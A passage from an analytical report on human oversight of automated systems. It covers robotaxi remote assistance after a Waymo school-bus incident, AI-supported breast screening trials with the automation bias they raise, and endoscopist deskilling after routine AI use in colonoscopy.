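or about 1 in 22. That is already too high for driving past children, and it assumes that the assistant has no more trouble with this bus than with any other. If whatever confused the software also makes the assistant miss 20 percent of active signals in such scenes, the chance rises to 32 percent. The percentages are invented, but they show why a second opinion would be worth having before the car moves. Waymo could ask for one only after a "No", from an assistant who had not seen the first answer, and so keep most of the benefit of a two-person rule at a fraction of the cost.

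Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection caused the error. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems a likely cause, because the assistant was in Michigan and the office's concerns about both mostly relate to Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

### What companies disclose about their assistants

Six of the seven companies employ assistants only in the United States. About half of Waymo's are in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. The letters and the senator's report give these details:

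| Company | Location | US driving licence | Training and hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | All | Courses, shadowing and assisted practice; 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | Michigan | All | Simulation, certification, then supervised work with live vehicles; shifts of 7¾ hours |
| Motional | Nevada | All but a few with a physical disability | About 60 days of training |
| Nuro | United States | All | Structured qualification, few details |
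| Tesla | Texas, California | All, for at least three years | Classroom, driving and simulated cases; about 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Not required in the Philippines | Separate certification for different kinds of request |

A driving licence shows that someone has learned the rules of the road, including the rule about school buses, but not that they can interpret a strobing light on a screen. Waymo's certification for particular requests may therefore be the more relevant qualification, depending on what its tests contain.

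Some controls deal with weaknesses that Uber did not address. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach, blocks video streaming at workstations and requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. But its response to error focuses on the individual. An assistant who handles a request badly practises on a simulation of the event, attends a counselling session and can lose the job if the problem persists. Aurora says it investigates how an error happened and may change its tools or procedures as a result. That approach is more likely to find a badly worded question, which would also mislead the next assistant.

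All seven companies refused to publish how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo argues that the raw number is not very informative, because most requests resolve themselves. But outsiders need it to estimate an assistant's workload or error rate. Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on human attention per mile. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, so they can give at most 4,200 minutes of attention per hour. The fleet covers more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour, which leaves at most 11 seconds of attention per mile. If each request took half a minute, the assistants could answer at most about one for every three miles driven, though the true rate may be far lower.

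### A team sized for an ordinary day

Staffing depends on the number of cars on the road, the requests per car-hour that need a person, and the minutes each request takes. Suppose that 3,000 cars are on the road, each making one such request an hour, and that each request takes one minute. The number of assistants busy on average is then

3,000 × 1 × 1 / 60 = 50.

A team of 70 has comfortable spare capacity. If requests arrive at random, only about 1 in 200 would have to wait for a free assistant, according to the usual formula for call centres.

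That formula fails when many cars need help for the same reason. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure put out the traffic lights. It gives no figures for the assistants' workload, so the rest of this example is hypothetical. Suppose 750 of the 3,000 cars are in the affected city, each needs help at every dark junction, and a request now takes two minutes because the scene is confusing.

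The other 2,250 cars still occupy 37.5 assistants, which leaves 32.5 for the city. At two minutes per request, they can handle about 16 requests a minute, so each of the 750 cars there gets through one junction every 46 minutes. If the cars would otherwise reach a dark junction after five minutes of driving, the company would need about 214 assistants for that city alone to answer every request immediately. It would have to more than triple its team, and most of the extra assistants would have nothing to do on a normal day.

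The queue also creates pressure to sacrifice accuracy for speed. An assistant who spends half as long on each request releases twice as many cars, so managers have a reason to want quick answers just when the scenes are unfamiliar. Applying a single answer to every car at the same junction would shorten the queue, but one error would then affect them all. It would be safer to reduce the number of requests in advance, by programming the cars to handle a dark traffic light without help and by having a procedure for taking cars off the road early in a power failure.

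### Whether the car keeps control

The companies mainly argue that their software does all the driving and can reject bad advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Markey's office replies that the Austin car followed unsafe advice anyway. Both are right, but they are describing different kinds of advice. The software can check a suggested path against its sensor data and reject it if following it would cause a collision. It has much less to check a factual answer against when it asked the question because its sensor data was inconclusive. In Austin, the software controlled the steering and brakes throughout, but the car had stopped for the bus and drove past it after the assistant answered "No".

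Designers can guard against a missing answer from a remote assistant more easily than against a wrong one. Aurora requires that its trucks remain safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway, and Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection. This protects the people nearby as long as the vehicle can find somewhere harmless to stop, which the cars in San Francisco apparently could not do.

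Waymo also cites its safety record. By its own count, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. This figure covers the software and the assistants together, so it does not separate out the assistants' contribution. Assistants also do more than answer questions. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

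Waymo's safety chief told CBS News that its cars handle school buses better than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. The events of 12 January give his claim some support, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's. However, far more people than Waymos drive in Austin, so a fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses each group encountered. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) counts 23 Waymo violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January, but includes only those that two school districts recorded. One driver's bad habit affects one car, whereas the August release gave Waymo's whole fleet the same fault, which a successful fix would remove from every car.

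### Who answers for the assistant

According to Markey's office, no US federal standard governs remote assistance. NHTSA can examine it indirectly through its power to investigate defects. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo nearly six weeks before the wrong answer in Austin, defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle". The agency asked what part assistants play when a car meets a stopped school bus, what criteria they use to let the car proceed, and how Waymo designs changes to their screens. The answers would give an analyst most of what they need to explain the later error.

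Nuro told Markey that California's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews each of the company's assistants based in the state and adds them to its permits. This qualification control can keep out someone with a bad driving record. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead regulates the organisation, by licensing operators of cars that travel without a responsible occupant. A duty on the organisation is better suited to the Austin error. Reviewing the assistant's record would probably not have revealed the double question. The company wrote that question, and it also decides how many assistants are on duty and whether one "No" is enough to move the car.

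## Breast screening with AI in place of a second reader

European breast screening programmes have long required double reading, in which two radiologists judge each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) and a third radiologist or a meeting settles disagreements. This separates responsibilities by having a second person repeat the same job, so it takes about twice the work, and radiologists are scarce. ICT&Health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* reports a 29 percent shortage of clinical radiologists in the UK, forecast to reach 39 percent by 2029. Researchers in several countries have therefore tested machine-learning software that does some of the second reader's work.

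### What a second reader adds

Double reading varies by country. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In the UK, a third reader decides when the first two disagree. In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second reader can see the first reader's assessment, which makes the check less independent.

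*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is a modest gain for a programme that finds five or six per 1,000. A retrospective study, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, helps to explain it. Of the 2,041 cancers in the study, screening had found 1,479, and the other 562 were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

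The first reader had flagged 63.7 percent of all these cancers, and the two readers' combined decision raised this to 73.9 percent. If the second reader had been as good as the first and their errors had been unrelated, they would together have missed about 13 percent. They missed 26 percent, so the second reading recovered only about 28 percent of the cancers the first had missed. Much of this dependence comes from both readers seeing the same image. Some interval cancers are too small to see at screening or have not yet formed, so a second reader cannot find them. Lång and colleagues report that only about 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

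Software may miss different cancers than a human reader does. In the retrospective study, the software at one setting flagged as many cancers as the first reader, 1,301, but a different set. It flagged 139 of the interval cancers, compared with the first reader's 39, and 100 fewer of the cancers that screening had found. When the researchers simulated replacing one reader with the software, the total rose from 1,509 cancers to 1,555. However, nobody had recalled women based on the software's results, so further tests at the time might not have found some of the extra cancers.

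### MASAI: the score decides how many people look

A randomised trial can show what happens when radiologists act on the software's output. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI-supported reading worked:

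1. A commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious spots, but readers were supposed to turn the marks on only after reading the image without them.
4. Readers were told to recall women in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

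The trial kept some conventional controls. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and any reader could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which went to standard double reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results and adds the cancers that appeared between screenings.

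| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29 percent more cancers than without it, with 44 percent fewer readings and almost no additional false positives. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was 12 percent lower, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so they could conclude that AI-supported reading was no worse by that standard, but not that it was better.

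The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may account for part of this difference of about 65, and the rest were probably a mixture of cancers that the next screening would have found and cancers that would never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers, called overdiagnosis, raises sensitivity without helping anyone. The lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase, which is reassuring, but MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

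Removing most of the second readings probably caused few missed cancers because the software gave most cancers its top score of 10. In earlier studies, 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening received that score. If the same were true of the 262 cancers in the standard group, 26 to 34 of them would have scored lower and had only one reader. A first reader alone missed about 15 percent of screen-detected cancers in the retrospective study, so a single reader would have missed about four or five of these. This estimate combines data from different programmes and assumes that a low score does not make the remaining reader less careful.

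The researchers intended the score to create what Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias", in which readers are more suspicious of high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. This is a deliberate use of automation bias, and it helps when the score is right. But when a cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads the images, and that radiologist expects to find nothing. Invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see, was the only main type that radiologists found less often in the AI group (31 cases compared with 40). The difference could easily be due to chance, and a separate study did not find that the software gives these cancers lower scores.

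MASAI also compared AI-supported reading with a fairly weak form of double reading, since the second reader in Skåne could see the first reader's opinion. Two readers who worked separately might have found more cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre España's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* note that the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

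### PRAIM: a warning after the human judgement

In the German PRAIM study, every examination still had two readers. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the screening of 461,818 women by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software, made by Vara, tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists could see the tag before reading. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5 percent. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, the software displayed a warning, marked the suspicious area, and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

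In the AI group, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. Its warning appeared in 2,233 of them, and radiologists changed their judgement in 1,077. Of these women, 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other reader might have caught a few of them.

PRAIM was a non-randomised study in which radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported viewer. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used it. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software had better tools for difficult images. The control group therefore contained more of the suspicious cases.

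PRAIM had to change its planned analysis. It estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given who read it and whether the software had tagged it as normal, then gave most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. Before this adjustment, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After it, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). Recalls were slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. The adjustment passed several checks, but more than half of the estimated benefit depends on it, and some of the researchers work for Vara. MASAI is therefore stronger evidence that AI helps, but PRAIM shows more about how radiologists respond to a warning.

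In PRAIM, the "normal" tag may also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with the tag, while those in the control group found 25 among 107,164. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36. The shortfall of 16 could be due to chance or to differences between the groups, but it is also consistent with radiologists looking less carefully at images they believed to be normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these images, compared with 30 on images with no tag or warning. Even if the tag caused the whole shortfall, it is much smaller than the 204 cancers found after a warning.

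### Experiments with wrong advice

Laboratory experiments give a much bleaker picture of how radiologists use AI. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

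| Experience | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. The experiment compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with unaided reading, so the drop in accuracy combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the benefit of correct ones. A wrong category also doesn't always change the woman's care, because two neighbouring categories can both mean she needs no further tests.

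In a later experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from the UK's national screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Sánchez reports that they read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they used AI. The test contained far more AI errors than a normal clinic would, and 10 readers are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the result suggests that even experienced readers can miss a cancer because the AI did not mark it.

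Experience may protect readers better against false marks than against missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on brain scans. When the AI marked something harmless, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63 to 23 percent among inexperienced readers and from 60 to 47 percent among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63 percent among very experienced ones. An expert can inspect a marked spot and recognise it as harmless, but has no mark to follow when the AI misses an abnormality.

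AI can still influence radiologists who judge a mammogram before seeing its output. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their ratings. Some changed the BI-RADS category because the AI's output showed them something they had overlooked, but others changed it because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence rating, the main reason was trust in the AI.

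### Why screening can improve anyway

The experiments and the screening programmes do not contradict each other, because a programme can lose some cancers to wrong advice and gain more from correct advice. Suppose the AI misses a share m of the cancers that readers could find, and that its silence lowers their sensitivity for those cancers by 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking study. If its correct prompts raise their sensitivity for the other cancers by g points, the programme breaks even when

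(1 − m) × g = m × 32.

If the AI misses 12 percent of these cancers, its prompts have to add about 4.4 points to make up for the loss. If it misses 30 percent, the share of wrong advice in the second part of the Dratsch experiment, they have to add nearly 14. The 12 percent is based on the earlier Transpara studies, where 10 to 13 percent of screen-detected cancers did not get the top score, so it only roughly indicates how often readers go without a useful prompt.

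The mix of cases also differs between screening and the Dratsch experiment. About 99 in 100 women at screening have no cancer, so even a good system produces many false alarms, and radiologists get used to rejecting them. In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 38.9 percent of the women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. In PRAIM, they rejected 52 percent of the warnings they saw, and only about one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. In the Dratsch experiment, the radiologists began with ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them good reason to trust the system.

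Across both PRAIM groups, radiologists found cancer in only 45 of 262,055 examinations tagged "normal", about one in 5,800. A radiologist could read these images for months without seeing the tag proved wrong, and so gets little practice at doubting it.

It also matters whether radiologists judge an image before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the Dratsch experiment, they saw the suggested category before choosing their own. In PRAIM, the warning appeared only after a radiologist had called the image unsuspicious, and in MASAI the marks were supposed to appear at the end. Radiologists in both programmes therefore had to look at suspicious images for themselves first, although they already had some idea of what to expect from the score or tag.

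Finally, the experiments tested people working alone, whereas the programmes kept other people involved. In PRAIM, 59 percent of the examinations in the AI group had one reader who did not use the AI viewer. That reader could still send the case to the consensus conference if the software misled the other reader. MASAI kept two readers for the examinations with the top score, which included most of the cancers.

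These differences make the programmes' success plausible, but the programmes did not measure how much each difference contributed. Their contributions could also change over time. In MASAI, the increase in cancers found was 20 percent among the first 80,000 women and 29 percent in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to read with the AI and come to trust it more. Greater trust is useful while the software remains accurate, but it would make a silent failure more harmful.

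### Four ways to combine a radiologist and AI

Hospitals can arrange the same radiologist and the same software in several ways, and each arrangement lets different errors through.

| Design | Errors it catches | Errors it spreads | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first: the reader sees its advice before judging | Cancers the reader would have overlooked and the AI marks | The AI's misses and false marks | What was on the screen and when; unaided readings of a sample |
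| Human first: the AI responds to the reader's judgement | Cancers the reader misses and the AI flags | False alarms the reader accepts | First judgement, warning, final judgement and the time of each |
| AI as a blind second reader: neither sees the other's result | Misses by either, if the conference recalls the woman | None during reading, but some possible at the conference | Both separate judgements and the conference's reasons |
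| AI as a sorter: its score decides who reads the image | Few directly, but it directs readers' time to likely cancers | Low scores for cancers, which then get less attention | Score, threshold, software version, number of readers and later diagnoses |

Errors are hardest to analyse under the AI-first design. Suppose a woman learns she has breast cancer 14 months after a clear result, and the tumour is visible on the old mammogram. The record shows that the AI marked nothing and the radiologist called the image normal. An analyst cannot tell whether the radiologist would have missed the tumour anyway or stopped looking because there was no mark. The human-first design would at least record a judgement the radiologist made before the AI's response.

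Having the radiologist read first also has weaknesses. A safety net like PRAIM's corrects missed cancers but not unnecessary suspicion. Radiologists may also grow complacent because they expect the software to catch what they miss. To detect this, a hospital would have to compare their first judgements with readings made without a safety net. The record should also include rejected warnings. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156, and only follow-up over two or three years can show how many of the women concerned had cancer.

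A blind second reader preserves the most independence. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and examinations that the AI scored above a set threshold went to the consensus conference even if no radiologist had flagged them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this arrangement, which added the AI to two human readers. The study recorded every judgement separately, so its researchers could also calculate how one radiologist and the AI would have done without the second radiologist. According to Eisemann and colleagues, that pair found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, with 4 percent fewer recalls.

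The larger gain in a British study is less certain. MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* reports that using AI as the second reader raised detection from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women. But the analysis used old scans, and the increase appears to include cancers that doctors diagnosed only later. To catch these cancers earlier, a conference would have had to agree to recall the women, perhaps over the objection of the only radiologist who had read the scan. Conference members who know that only the AI flagged a scan may dismiss its finding too readily, or defer to it. Their decision would be more independent if they judged the marked area before learning whether the AI or a radiologist had marked it.

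Sorting saves the most work, but it is the most dangerous design when the software is wrong, because one low score can both remove a reader and lower the remaining reader's expectations. It also changes the mix of cases in each worklist. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, noted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets when targets are rarer. Removing half of the examinations would at most double the share of cancers among the rest, from 0.4 to 0.8 percent. The low-risk group would contain almost no cancers, so its readers would be doing the kind of monitoring that people do worst.

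Some programmes may consider leaving low-risk examinations unread. Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" examinations in PRAIM. Reading work would have fallen by 57 percent and recalls by 15 percent, while detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI. Screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those examinations. Even with a good average result, nobody could notice if the software began to miss more cancers, for example after a change of X-ray machine.

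MASAI and PRAIM each combined several designs, so a hospital that copied only one part could not count on the same results. MASAI sorted examinations and showed the score first and the marks last. PRAIM used a sorting tag and a warning that appeared only after the radiologist had read the images. Blind second reading seems the best starting point for a hospital that wants to learn from its errors, because it produces two separate judgements of every image. The hospital could introduce sorting once it knows where its radiologists and software go wrong.

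In any design that shortens or removes readings, checking a random sample of low-risk images will find errors slowly. A 5 percent sample of PRAIM's "normal" examinations would have contained only two or three of the 45 cancers that radiologists found there. Hospitals would learn more by using cancer registries to trace women diagnosed between screenings, then looking up each woman's stored score and the readers' judgements. They also need to store the software version. During PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and the AI models three times, so two women with identical mammograms could have received different advice.

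## Colonoscopy skills after routine use of AI

Colonoscopy researchers have measured how doctors perform with the software off as well as on, whereas the breast-screening programmes measured performance only while it was running. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera into the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube. The endoscopist is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer and can usually be removed during the procedure.

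The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. The rate does not measure how many adenomas the endoscopist missed, and a patient with three counts the same as a patient with one. It also depends on the patients, because men and older people have more adenomas. Still, a higher rate is associated with fewer later bowel cancers. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* reports that endoscopists miss 20 to 26 percent of adenomas in routine practice, so there is room to improve.

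Detection software analyses the camera's picture as the endoscopist works, using a neural network trained on labelled images and video. It draws a box around suspect tissue on the screen, and some systems also make a sound. The endoscopist then decides whether the box contains an adenoma or something harmless. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it cannot detect an adenoma hidden behind a fold.

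### The fall in detection in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021 as part of a trial, in which it switched on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from about three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after it, all performed without AI. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while staff got used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

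After the centres began using AI, the endoscopists' detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate in the 734 examinations with AI was 25.3 percent, also lower than before the centres had the software.

The fall varied greatly between centres. The counts published in the study give these rates without AI:

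| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why the rate fell more at Centre 3 than at Centre 2, but it could explain the overall fall only if the first three months had been unusually good for the four centres as a group.

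Endoscopists did not find fewer dangerous growths. They found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per examination in both periods, and six cancers before routine AI use and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline, but the measured decline was in ordinary adenomas.

### Other explanations for the fall

The trial assigned patients to AI or no AI, but nobody could randomly assign them to the months before or after AI was introduced. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the two patient groups a major concern. Budzyń and colleagues reply that the later group contained more men, which should have raised the detection rate, and was slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, so neither explains the fall. But the researchers did not know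 why 37 percent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. They also had no withdrawal times, and an endoscopist who withdraws the camera faster has less time to look.

The centres' work also changed when Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and they used the free capacity for patients from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. Endoscopists may not have been busier overall, since they had stopped screening, but their patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues list this as a possible source of bias.

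The rate with AI makes this explanation more plausible. It was 3 points below 28.4 percent, when it should have been well above that if the patients had been the same and the software had helped as much as it does in most trials. Either the patients or working conditions had changed, or the endoscopists were also looking less carefully with the software on. The study can't separate these possibilities.

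Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost a skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that other changes over time are unlikely to explain the fall, because such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months. But for the same reason, they probably did not forget how to recognise an adenoma after three months with AI. A change in attention seems more likely, and the researchers suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025), a reporter for Fortune, that the results had surprised him and that over-reliance might be part of the cause. A new routine might restore attention fairly quickly, without the retraining that a lost skill would need.

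The evidence on attention is indirect. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that endoscopists may wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. The experiment measured eye movements with AI on, so it does not show whether the habit persists when AI is off.

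### Studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. Mori also worked on the Polish study. In this Norwegian trial, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more.

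| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they were using it. Their rate was higher after AI than before, but the three endoscopists with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in the last phase. Adjusting for differences between endoscopists removed almost all of the increase. The experienced group's rate hardly changed, but its confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 points, so the trial does not rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland.

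The Polish endoscopists also alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians worked without it for months in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once endoscopists stop using AI. If it faded within a few weeks, the average for the last phase would largely hide it. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, where AI makes the most difference and where a loss of attention might also matter most.

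Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with it to 2,356 examined without it. Detection rates without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who started with a rate of at least 25 percent continued to improve, and those who started lower stayed about the same.

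Endoscopists could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The patients were also imperfectly matched. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group confirmed that endoscopists had found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of patients examined without AI and 0.7 percent of those examined with it. These cancers averaged about 2 centimetres, too large for AI to make much difference to detection, so the group attributed the gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients.

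Sánchez's 2026 literature review found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described that study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials in their reply to letters about it. The Polish and Norwegian results are consistent with a temporary loss of attention, but also with a change in the Polish patients.

### How often AI must be available

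Most randomised trials find that AI raises detection while it is in use. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without it. The benefit is smaller where endoscopists already have high detection rates. A trial abstract in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* reports detection rates of 54.7 percent with AI and 53.9 percent without. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* also found no clear overall improvement in detection, although junior endoscopists benefited. Much of the gain comes from very small adenomas. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancers or deaths.

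Budzyń and colleagues suggest that these trials may exaggerate the benefit. If endoscopists in a trial regularly use AI and do worse without it, the comparison group performs below the normal standard. Zhou thinks this claim is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each comparison group had used AI.

A hospital that accepts the Polish result as real can calculate how often AI must be available to make up for the loss. Suppose detection without AI falls from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, and detection with AI is 34 percent. The 34 percent is illustrative, but close to what the 44 trials would predict, since their average relative gain of 21 percent would raise 28.4 to about 34.4. If s is the share of examinations with AI, the hospital breaks even when

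34s + 22.4(1 − s) = 28.4,

which gives s = 6.0 / 11.6, or about 52 percent. Below that share, the hospital would find adenomas in fewer patients than before it bought the software. The answer depends heavily on the two rates:

| Detection with AI | Detection without AI, after exposure | Share of examinations that need AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 26.8% (smallest fall in the confidence interval) | 22% |
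| 34% | 22.4% | 52% |
| 34% | 17.9% (largest fall in the confidence interval) | 65% |
| 30% | 22.4% | 79% |
| 25.3% (the Polish rate) | 22.4% | No share is enough |

Having AI in only a few rooms is the worst arrangement, because every endoscopist may come to rely on it while most patients are examined without it. A hospital with AI in every room would do much better. If the software failed on 5 percent of days, average detection would still be 33.4 percent, but detection on those days would be 22.4 percent, and the patients examined then would not know. The average would also be lower if the software became less accurate on the other days. An endoscopist who has stopped searching independently is less likely to notice when the software begins to miss adenomas.

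### What a qualification should show

The Polish endoscopists were highly qualified by the usual standards, so a certificate or a count of past procedures may not show how well someone now works without AI. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) want hospitals to require competence both with and without AI, and to audit the two separately. They also recommend scheduled periods with AI off, in routine work or in simulation.

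A separate audit of examinations without AI is sensible, but it would be slow to detect a decline in an individual endoscopist. With the same error risks as in the phone factory's test, a hospital would need about 330 such examinations per endoscopist to detect a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The Polish endoscopists averaged 34 each in the three months after AI was introduced, and at that rate an individual result would take about two and a half years. A department could detect a general decline within months by pooling its endoscopists' results, but it would need another test to identify who had declined.

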